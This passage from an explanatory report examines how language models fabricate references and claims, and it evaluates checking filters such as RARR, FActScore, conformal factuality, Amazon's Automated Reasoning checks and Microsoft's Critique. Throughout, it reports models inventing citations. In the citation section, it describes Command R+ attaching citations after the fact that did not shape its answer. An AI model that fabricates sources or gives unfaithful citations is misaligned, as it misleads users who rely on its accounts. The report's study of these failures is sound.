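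The rates also depend on the subject and the date. Averaged over all models, they ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries. Among references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Most of the models can have been trained on little or nothing from 2025. A ranking based on recent papers could differ considerably from one based on classics.

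Switching on search and step-by-step reasoning raised the average only slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's rate rose to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues turned these features on through an outside service and acknowledge that this may not have activated each company's full search system, so the result is poor evidence that search doesn't help.

Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from search tools built for academic work and found almost no fabrications. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation, so his result is weak evidence about the language models inside them. The remaining errors were real papers that didn't support the claims they were cited for and wrong details copied from the index.

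### Invalid references in published papers

The 2.2 million references came from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 604 (1.07%) had at least one invalid reference. The yearly rate stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain the errors in earlier papers. The increase in 2025 is a better guide to the effect of chatbots. If the 2020–2024 average of 0.89% is the normal rate of human error, about 105 more of the 14,607 papers from 2025 contain errors than expected. Xu and colleagues suspect AI tools that write whole sections of a paper, but they say they can't establish the cause from their data.

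Even if chatbots caused the entire increase, models may not have become more likely to fabricate references. More authors may have started using chatbots, or the same authors may have checked less. Authors and reviewers also remove an unknown number of invented references before publication, so the 1.07% figure mostly measures how well people check. In a survey of 94 researchers by the same team, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them.

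arXiv, the site where many physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, also holds authors responsible. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on X how it would penalize unchecked AI output. As FlowingData (2026) quotes him, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", and this includes incorrect references. Research Information gives the penalty as a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will.

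The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model wrote. Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. A failed index search falls well short of that standard. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

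## Checking and rewriting an answer claim by claim: RARR and its successors

Most answers consist mainly of ordinary statements, with few links or references, and a filter that checks those statements has to find its own evidence. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) described such a system in *RARR*, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. It takes a passage from any language model, searches the web for evidence on each point, and edits the parts that the evidence contradicts. Later systems kept most of these steps, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still used RARR as a comparison.

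### Correcting one false claim out of three

One passage in the RARR paper makes three claims about India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which reviewed government salaries. It gives Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur as the head, 2014 as the year the commission began, and 2016 as the year it submitted its report. The first two are true, but the commission reported in November 2015. RARR handles the passage in four steps:

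1. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, writes search questions that together cover every point in the passage. One might ask when the commission submitted its report. RARR runs this step three times and pools the questions, since a single run can miss something.
2. For each question, RARR fetches five pages through Google Search, cuts them into overlapping windows of four sentences, and keeps the window that a separate model ranks as most relevant.
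3. PaLM works out which answer the passage implies and which answer the evidence implies, then compares them. The answers match for Mathur and for 2014, so RARR leaves those claims alone. For the report, the passage implies 2016 and the evidence 2015.
4. PaLM picks out the words that need changing and rewrites the passage, so 2016 becomes 2015. RARR throws away any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the passage.

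RARR then attaches up to five of the evidence snippets, chosen to cover as many of the questions as possible.

The wording of the questions affects what the search finds. In another passage, a model had claimed that California produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues searched for that sentence, they got an article that repeated the claim. When they searched for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they got a newer article that named South Carolina. The results don't establish which article is right, but searching for the model's own sentence was likely to turn up agreement whether or not the claim was true.

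The agreement test in step 3 is also important because without it, RARR edits the passage to fit every snippet it finds. One passage said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search found a general page about ships' ballast water spreading marine species. The page didn't contradict the passage, but the version without the test still replaced the currents with ballast water.

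### Attribution and preservation

Gao and colleagues scored each revision in two ways. The first, *attribution*, is the share of sentences that the attached evidence fully supports, according to human annotators. A sentence with one wrong detail gets no credit, so the pay commission passage scored 50% before the edit and 100% after it.

*Preservation* measures how much of the original survives. Annotators first decide whether the revision keeps the original intent, which gives 1 or 0. That number is then multiplied by a similarity score based on the count of single-character edits:

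preservation = intent × max(1 − lev(original, revision) / length(original), 0)

Changing 2016 to 2015 is one edit in a passage of 131 characters, so the similarity is about 0.99.

Scoring filters on attribution alone would reward those that delete too much. EFEC, an earlier system that worked from the same evidence, cut the pay commission passage to one sentence about the commission's creation in 2014. That sentence is fully supported by the evidence but omits Mathur and the report.

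| Text | System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, factual questions | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |
| | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| PaLM, step-by-step reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6% |
| | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 3.8% |
| LaMDA, conversation | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 78.1% |
| | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 23.7% |

These percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots because PaLM and LaMDA are Google models from 2022 and each set had only 150 test passages. The trade-off between the two measures still applies to any filter that rewrites answers.

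Even on its best set of passages, RARR left more than half of the sentences without full support. Much of that was avoidable, since the researchers preserved 88% of the text when they edited 30 of the PaLM passages by hand until the evidence supported everything.

The gap comes partly from weak search results and partly from RARR's rule of editing a claim only when the evidence contradicts it. Suppose a chatbot invents a village festival that no web page mentions. The search returns pages about other things, none of which contradict the festival, so RARR leaves it in the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't source, including hallucinated ones. It is therefore better at fixing mistakes about well-documented subjects than at removing claims that are entirely made up.

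The "before" scores depend heavily on the search, so they don't measure only how often the models make things up. The same unedited PaLM answers scored 35.4% with the evidence RARR found and 18.3% with the evidence found by LaMDA's own research-and-revise routine, which the researchers also tested. Obvious statements can also lower a model's score. The search did poorly on "Video games require electricity", for example, because few people write articles stating it.

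RARR also introduced errors. One passage correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page about watching it on MeTV, which shows reruns, and RARR replaced NBC with MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left unchanged the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. Overall, the edits improved accuracy on factual questions by roughly 5% and slightly reduced it on reasoning questions.

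### From passages to atomic facts

RARR asks questions about a whole passage. FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring biographies written by chatbots, instead splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It checks each statement against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. In the pay commission passage, it would accept the 2014 date and reject the 2016 one, although both are in the same sentence. FActScore only produces a score, but a filter can use the results of the same checks to delete or rewrite individual claims. Later versions search the web instead of Wikipedia.

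Chain-of-Verification, which Meta researchers introduced in 2023, uses no outside evidence in its basic form. The model drafts an answer and writes questions that would test it. It then answers those questions, ideally in separate prompts that leave out the draft, and revises the draft to match. This can catch errors that the model makes in a long answer but not when asked directly, such as a wrong date. If the model gives the same wrong date both times, the method misses the error.

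Some consumer products also use search-based checking. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Double-check response" option in Google's Gemini app, which highlights accurate claims in green and dubious ones in red. Users can click on a claim to see the sources. Gemini offers the option only for certain responses, and users have to select it. Like the CourtListener connector for Claude, it does little for users who don't already suspect a problem.

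### How splitting goes wrong

Smaller claims are easier to check, but there are more of them. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of splitting text in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. FActScore's prompt, run on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 22.92 claims per text, and 72.56 for long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Their own splitter, the same model after training for the task, averaged 8.14 claims per text and led to better verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 71.75 compared with 65.51.

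Each extra claim requires another search and adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, and a sentence passes only if all its claims do. A true sentence split into 3 claims then passes 86% of the time (0.95³), and one split into 11 passes 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). FActScore's prompt split single sentences from Perplexity's chatbot into about 11 claims.

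Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. "It was created in 2014" can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to, so a good splitter has to replace "it" with the commission's name. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a rigid method that sorts every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims about Wikipedia articles, this lowered the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%.

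That loss comes more from the fixed slots than from splitting itself. When Dey and Collomosse split claims into atomic facts, accuracy ranged from 5.3 points lower to 4.6 points higher than with no splitting, across two models and four sets of claims. Even with the fixed slots, checking the evidence again against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

The opposite error is to accept a compound claim because each part has support somewhere. Suppose a chatbot writes that Mathur headed the pay commission that reported in 2008. One page confirms that he headed a pay commission, and another confirms that a pay commission reported in 2008. A filter that checks each part separately would accept the claim, even though the pages are about different commissions.

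An accuracy score can hide this problem. In one test on claims about events, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time when asked directly. But of the claims it called supported, only 29.7% had a cited passage that backed the whole claim. The automatic check that produced this figure tends to be too strict. In a separate comparison with human labels, it recognised 79% of the supported claims. The true share is therefore probably somewhat higher, but it would still be low for a filter that shows users the passage as proof.

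Dey and Collomosse then added a second verifier, which could keep or overturn the first verdict. It reduced errors from combining unrelated passages. It did much less where the first stage had picked a passage about the wrong person or property, because the verifier can't add evidence that the first stage didn't select. It can still reject the claim, but if the claim was true, the user loses a correct statement.

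### When the checker has the evidence and still gets it wrong

Microsoft sells a version of this filter that doesn't need a web search. Groundedness detection in Azure, its cloud service, compares an answer with documents that the customer supplies, and a correction feature rewrites sentences that the documents don't support. If those documents are out of date, the filter can flag a correct sentence and rewrite it with outdated information, such as last year's price.

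Mulakkayala and colleagues' checker does much the same job, and it flagged most of the unsupported claims but also 27% of the supported ones. Azure's rates may be quite different, but a service that rewrites whatever it flags can damage good sentences, and its customers need to know how often that happens with their own documents.

With supplied documents, finding evidence becomes easier and judging it becomes the main problem. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the two. They used 293 claims from three fact-checking benchmarks and had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, judge each claim from at most eight passages. They ran the test once with tiny collections that held almost nothing but the reference evidence, and once with the whole of Wikipedia or thousands of archived web pages. The table covers the errors on claims for which the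 benchmark supplies evidence:

| What happened to the reference evidence | Tiny collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped before the verdict | 2 | 3 |
| Complete, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With tiny collections, the model made 56 of the 62 errors even though it had all the reference evidence. That result is relevant to a service like Azure's when the customer supplies a few short documents. The second column is a better guide for a filter that searches the web, and most errors there occurred when evidence was missing or had not been retrieved. The columns are not perfectly comparable because, for claims from real-world news, the full test checks whether the search reached each cited page, not whether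 it found the right paragraph.

One of the 56 errors concerns a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The search found a sentence that refutes the claim, and the model reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported the claim, a safety rule changed the verdict to "not enough information".

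Given that verdict, a filter that deletes everything unverified would remove the false claim, but one that follows RARR's rule and edits only when the evidence disagrees with a claim would leave it in place. In all five cases of this kind, the model's reasoning contained the correct verdict, so a better rule could have recovered it.

Some of the safety rules did more harm than good. One required an extra check whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words. A claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" triggered it because the program classified "states" as a verb of speech. The extra check withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On the 100 real-world claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Pavlíček and colleagues noticed the drop only because they had saved the verdicts from before and after the rules were applied, which is a practical reason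 to keep a filter log.

The claims most relevant to fabrication are those that the benchmark labels as lacking enough evidence. The checker got 49 of these 65 claims right with the tiny collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Of the 51 it got wrong with Wikipedia, it called 48 supported or refuted, and the other 3 were technical failures. The researchers didn't check whether Wikipedia settles some of these claims, so part of the drop may come from the labels. If the drop is real, a plausible invention about a well-covered subject could easily pass the checker.

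Searching more did not clearly improve accuracy. With the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches used about 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. On 714 further claims, the agent was 1.5 percentage points less accurate, with a margin of error that includes zero. Verdicts also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the single search on the tiny collections, the model received identical input for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20, so a filter could pass a draft on one run and reject the same draft on another.

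These results mostly come from testing one small model on claims that the developers had already used while building the system. Nine other open models also returned "not enough information" for claims with a definite answer, and larger models did not consistently do so less often. None of the ten was a leading commercial model, which might judge evidence much better.

### Citations added after the answer

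RARR adds a citation to a sentence that the model wrote from memory. A reader who sees the citation will probably assume that the sentence came from the cited page.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish two properties of a citation. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if the source was also among the documents the model received and affected what the model wrote. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany based only on its training, then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. They call citations added in a separate later step unfaithful "by design".

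In the pay commission passage, RARR took the corrected year, 2015, from the evidence, while Mathur's name and 2014 came from PaLM's memory. The finished answer cites the same snippet for all three.

Citing while writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's model for answering from documents and citing them. They added short phrases that the model had cited, usually two to four words, to the end of other documents and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was on a relevant topic but the model hadn't cited it before.

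This suggests that the model often looks for matching words after settling on an answer. This evidence is indirect, because adding a phrase also changes what the model reads and may change how it writes the answer. The 57% figure comes from a test of planted phrases in one model, so it doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

*C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that examine a model's internal signals after it has answered and try to trace parts of the text back to the sources it used. These methods could help when the model had documents to work from, but they can't connect a closed-book answer to a page that a filter found later, because the model never read that page while writing.

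Many users don't need to know where a claim came from. Schwartz, for example, needed real cases that supported his argument, and a case found after ChatGPT wrote the sentence would have worked just as well.

There is some evidence that adding citations after an answer is written serves readers better than citing while writing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind, nearly all built on Llama 3.1 8B. Human raters found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers with later citations, compared with 69% of the others. They also found invented or unlisted citations in 37% and 41% of answers, respectively. Those rates probably overstate how often citations were invented, because they include real sources missing from the test's reference list.

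The advantage varied. On short factual claims, citing while writing scored at best 94% for correctness, but those citations covered only 27% of the expected sources. Citing afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. Someone who wants a few reliable sources might prefer citing while writing, and someone who wants to check a whole report might prefer citing afterwards.

Citations can also help people notice errors. In an experiment by Law and colleagues, 90 people judged claims about website data, some of which were false. They rated the false claims as less accurate when shown citations than when shown computer code or no explanation. But those citations showed the calculation behind each number, so readers could see where it went wrong, which they couldn't do if the citation were a web page that repeated the false claim.

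That is a problem even for users who only want supporting evidence. A filter that searches for a page that matches the claim can find one for any popular misconception, as the peach search nearly did. RARR's neutral questions reduce the risk, but it still checks each claim against one snippet per question. A filter that also searched for contradicting pages and showed them to the reader would give better grounds for trust.

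Citations added after the draft is written are of little use for judging the model itself, because RARR can turn a draft with the right date and a draft with the wrong one into the same sentence with the same source. Only a record of the edits would show the difference, and a developer would still have to separate real corrections from cases like MeTV, where the draft was right and the filter was wrong.

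## Filters that promise a bound on errors: conformal factuality and Amazon's automated reasoning checks

A developer can measure how many errors RARR leaves in a set of test answers, but has no promise about its error rate on later answers. Two other kinds of filter come with one. Conformal factuality is a statistical method that lets the developer choose a target, such as 90%, and then deletes claims so that at least that share of answers should contain nothing false. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to compare an answer with a company's rules, and Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%.

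### Choosing the cut-off

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into short claims and give each claim a confidence score. The score that worked best for them needs no search. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of those answers that repeat the claim. The filter then deletes every claim below a cut-off, which the developer finds in four steps:

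1. Have the model answer n questions, and have people label every claim in the answers as true or false. These are the calibration answers.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer has claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the one at 0.6 is false. The cut-off has to be just above 0.6, which also deletes the true claim at 0.4.
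3. Sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the share of answers that may contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use that cut-off for all new answers.

With 100 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. At the 91st cut-off, 91 of the calibration answers keep only true claims and the other 9 keep at least one false one. For a new answer, the guarantee is

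P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

To prove this, suppose someone also worked out the lowest safe cut-off for the new answer. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the calibration questions, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the calibration cut-offs. It falls at or below the 91st in 91 of 101 cases, or 90.1% of the time. Using the 90th would give only 89.1%, just short of the target.

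*Exchangeability* is the condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones. It holds if the developer draws the calibration questions at random from the questions users will ask and keeps the same model and scoring method.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, including the random scores that Mohri and Hashimoto used as a baseline. A bad scoring method makes the filter delete more true claims. In the worst case it deletes the whole answer, and an empty answer counts as correct because it contains nothing false.

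The guarantee also applies to whole answers. Under a 90% guarantee, 10% of answers may contain errors, and each of those could have one false claim or ten, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 90% of the delivered claims are true.

### An average over questions

The 90% is an average over all the questions users ask. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people and 20% are about obscure ones. If the filter leaves 97.5% of the answers about famous people and 60% of the answers about obscure people free of errors, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. But someone who asks only about obscure people gets an error in two out of every five answers.

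Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that, even after filtering, answers about underrepresented subjects were substantially less likely to be correct. They extended the method so that the guarantee can account for the question's characteristics. It still cannot give a guarantee for each individual question, because the only evidence of how far to trust the scores comes from other questions.

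The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 answers from each of three test sets, then split each set in half 1,000 times, using one half to choose the cut-off and the other to test it. The results averaged close to the target, but individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers. With 100 calibration answers and a 90% target, the true rate would typically be within about 3 points of the target. A developer who calibrates once could therefore get a true rate of 87% without knowing it.

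### How much text survives

In the original experiments, the share of claims the filter had to delete depended on how often GPT-4 was wrong to begin with. Only about a quarter of its short biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims, and the filter had to delete around half of all claims to raise that to about 80%. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from around 75%. On math problems, the same gain required deleting only about 10% of the claims.

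The claims left after filtering may not answer the question. In one example, GPT-4 was asked to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong and gave the sum as 3i instead of i. The filter kept correct steps from the solution, but it can't work out the right sum.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured how many answers still contained any claims and whether those claims were enough to answer the question. At high factuality targets, the filter often left answers empty or with very little information. Using a larger model to score the claims didn't reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did about as well as the large ones, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

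A filter can also make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it. A model that is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on can still say he was born in Kentucky. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) takes this approach and finds a similar trade-off, in which answers become more accurate as they become less specific. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) controls errors during generation, by sampling from answers whose claims have high confidence scores. It reports more useful answers than deletion gives at the same target, especially when claims depend on one another, as the steps of a proof do.

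### The same guarantee for a worse model

If a developer calibrates the filter separately for each model, two models that fabricate at different rates can have the same 90% guarantee. A model that gets 3 claims in 10 wrong needs a higher cut-off than one that gets 1 in 10 wrong, so the filter might keep only 4 in 10 of its claims, compared with 8 in 10 of the better model's. The amount of deleted text can therefore help show which model fabricates less.

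In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in a set of biographies with plausible false ones, in effect simulating a worse model. When they set the filter's cut-off using calibration answers with fewer planted errors, the share of correct answers stayed well below the target. With enough planted errors in the calibration answers, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty.

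How much the filter deletes is still an imperfect measure of the model, because it also depends on the scoring method. If a model repeats a false claim in all five extra answers, the claim gets a top score, and the filter has to delete nearly everything to remove it. A model that makes as many mistakes, but different ones each time, would lose much less text. Deletion rates are therefore most useful for comparing models when the questions, the target and the scoring method are the same.

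The calibration answers give a better measure. To set up the filter, someone has to check the model's unfiltered answers claim by claim, and the share of false claims directly measures how often the model is wrong on those questions. A developer who publishes the guarantee could publish that share too. Mohri and Hashimoto did something similar by reporting GPT-4's results before filtering, but their figure counts unverifiable claims as errors, so it isn't purely a rate of fabrication.

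### When the calibration no longer fits

Developers replace their models often, and labeling new calibration answers is slow. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a developer reuses old ones. They used the answers Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4 to set a cut-off for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of correct answers fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on math problems. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since people had checked GPT-4's claims while GPT-5-nano checked Qwen3-4B's. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and didn't work consistently with other models.

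Calibration can stop working even if the model stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested the general technique behind this filter on eight small models and four sets of questions. It kept the questions the same but changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, and the quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. When these settings changed after calibration, the guarantee was substantially less reliable than tests with unchanged settings had indicated. Companies may adjust such settings to cut costs, and users would have no way of knowing.

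These experiments changed the model, its settings or its answers, but a change in what users ask breaks the same assumption. In the example with famous and obscure people, if the share of questions about obscure people rises from 20% to 50%, the share of answers without errors falls from 90% to about 79%, even with the same model and filter.

### Checking an answer against written rules

Amazon's promise concerns whether an answer follows a company's own rules. The company uploads a document, such as an employee handbook, to Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for building products on language models. A language model turns the document into logical rules, which the company can review and correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud division, gives this example of a rule:

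if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

An employee tells a chatbot that she works full-time and has been with her employer for 18 months, and asks if she can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into two premises (isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18) and one claim (eligibleForParentalLeave is true). A *solver*, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares them with the rules. Here it returns VALID, which means the claim must be true. It would return INVALID if the claim had to be false, and SATISFIABLE if it could be either.

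The solver is useful when several rules interact. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom helped build the system at Amazon, describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In one example, a park has a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and discounted credits. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to get in, and a chatbot says no. Admission costs $35.75 at the ordinary senior price, so the answer looks right. But if the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9, the total falls to about $35.34, even though using credit reduces the senior discount. The solver returned SATISFIABLE and produced both scenarios. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

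### What the 99% measures

Amazon launched the service in August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the claim almost word for word and says the product's assurance comes from "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". Neither announcement defines accuracy or identifies the test that produced the figure.

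The likeliest source is a measure that An and colleagues call *soundness*:

soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved / all answers checked)

The test used 377 correct answers about policy documents and 186 that the service should not approve. Each was run three times, for 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved an answer in 10 of those decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions. If "detecting correct responses" means recognizing them as correct, the service did so 14.9% of the time. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

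The table shows what would happen if a product blocked every answer that a check didn't approve. The last three columns come from the paper's counts.

| Check | Soundness | Incorrect answers blocked | Correct answers blocked | Incorrect answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.1% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 95.2% | 72.0% | 7.8% |
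| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 91.2% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from one model | 93.0% | 78.9% | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| A check that approves nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | none approved |

Soundness also depends on the model that writes the answers. If a chatbot gives correct answers 99% of the time, a check that approves everything has a soundness of 99%. High soundness can therefore come from a careful check, an accurate chatbot or a check that rarely approves anything.

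An and colleagues acknowledge that a check can score higher on soundness by withholding approval, and they also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. For a bank's chatbot, wrongly telling a customer that she qualifies for an interest-free loan could be much worse than sending her question to an employee. This is a reasonable defense of the design, but the announcements omit how many correct answers the service fails to approve.

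### Where translation goes wrong

The mathematical guarantee of Amazon's automated reasoning checks applies only if the solver's input has been translated correctly. Language models do this translation, and AWS's documentation warns that the step "may contain errors". Before launch, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) described the tools behind the service as "not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true of the solver itself.

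The parental-leave rule shows how easily a translation can lose part of the meaning. The rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible, but it doesn't make everyone else ineligible. If the chatbot tells someone with 6 months of service that she can take leave, that rule alone can't refute the claim, so the solver returns SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. The solver's logic is correct, but the employer probably meant the handbook to exclude everyone else.

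An and colleagues found a similar problem with Ryanair's refund policy. A general rule gives no refund to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage makes an exception for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these into two contradictory rules, so the service rejected a correct answer about denied boarding.

Reviewing the Ryanair rules took several person-hours. Afterwards, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. With so few incorrect answers in the test, the true rate of approving them could still be 10% or more. The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because only about a third of the test cases were kept out of the review.

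To catch mistranslated answers, the service has several language models translate each one and compares the results. In the main test, requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but nearly halved correct approvals. Comparing translations can't catch a mistake that all three models make. The test may have been easier than real use, because the researchers made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. They acknowledge that chatbots' own errors may look different.

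Amazon's service doesn't check anything that the rules have no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might mark this VALID if no variable records whether the note is fake. Likewise, if a chatbot gives the right answer about parental leave and adds an invented court case to support it, the service can mark the claim about leave VALID without checking the case. It reports which parts it couldn't translate, but it never blocks anything itself, so the customer's software has to act on that warning.

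That software can also send a rejected answer back to the model with the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of answers marked VALID from 9% to 46%. Neither number measures how often the model was right. The service fails to approve many correct answers, so the model was probably right more than 9% of the time at first, and the 46% includes answers the model corrected only after receiving the solver's explanation.

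The INVALID results from the first round are more useful for judging the model, except those caused by faulty translation, because each one identifies the claim and the rule it breaks. AWS advises customers to log the rules that support a VALID answer for audits. In the same guidance, AWS tells them to rewrite or block an INVALID answer but doesn't mention keeping a record of it.

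## A second model reviews the draft: Microsoft's Critique

Amazon's checks need written rules to compare an answer with. No such rules exist for a long report on, say, the Saudi robotics market, so Microsoft uses a second language model to review the draft. Microsoft announced this feature, Critique, on March 30, 2026, for Researcher, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a company's own files to write long reports. OpenAI's GPT writes the draft, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user sees it.

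### What Claude checks and what it may change

The announcement, gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), lists three criteria for the review:

- **Source reliability:** the report should rely on reputable sources that suit the subject and that a reader can verify.
- **Completeness:** it should cover everything the user asked for and add relevant insights.
- **Evidence grounding:** every key claim needs a reliable source and a precise citation.

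Only the third directly targets fabrication. The reviewer is supposed to strengthen the report without becoming "a second author", but it also writes the improved version, so the user receives text that Claude has revised. The announcement doesn't mention any check on Claude's changes. Mulakkayala and colleagues' system, by comparison, checks each rewrite before accepting it.

Suppose a user asks which contracts Siemens has won in NEOM, Saudi Arabia's planned city, and GPT's draft includes an invented contract. If the draft gives no citation for it, Claude should detect the missing citation under the third criterion. If the draft cites a real Siemens press release about something else, Claude has to read the press release to catch the error. Microsoft doesn't explain whether Claude opens the cited pages or judges the claims from the draft and its training.

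Critique is still a preview. According to Microsoft's help page, it is available only to customers in the Frontier program, which gives early access to experimental features, and an administrator must first allow Anthropic's models. At launch, Critique was the default when users left the model picker on "Auto". By April 29, it ran only when the user selected it, according to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026). Microsoft first planned general release for July 2026. Its roadmap entry, *Critique in Researcher* (2026), updated on August 4, lists the release date as December and the feature as still in development.

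Microsoft announced another feature, Council, alongside Critique. It gives the same question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent, and each writes a full report. A third model then writes a cover letter on where the reports agree and differ. Council doesn't correct either report, so an invented contract stays in the report, but the user can see that only one report mentions it. The user then has to find out which report is right.

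### Where the 13.88% gain comes from

Microsoft tested Critique on a benchmark that researchers from Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, and from academia had published the month before. *DRACO* (2026) contains 100 research tasks based on requests from Perplexity's users. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, and a language model decides whether a report meets each one. The score is

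score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all positive criteria

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the score. The result can't go below 0% or above 100%.

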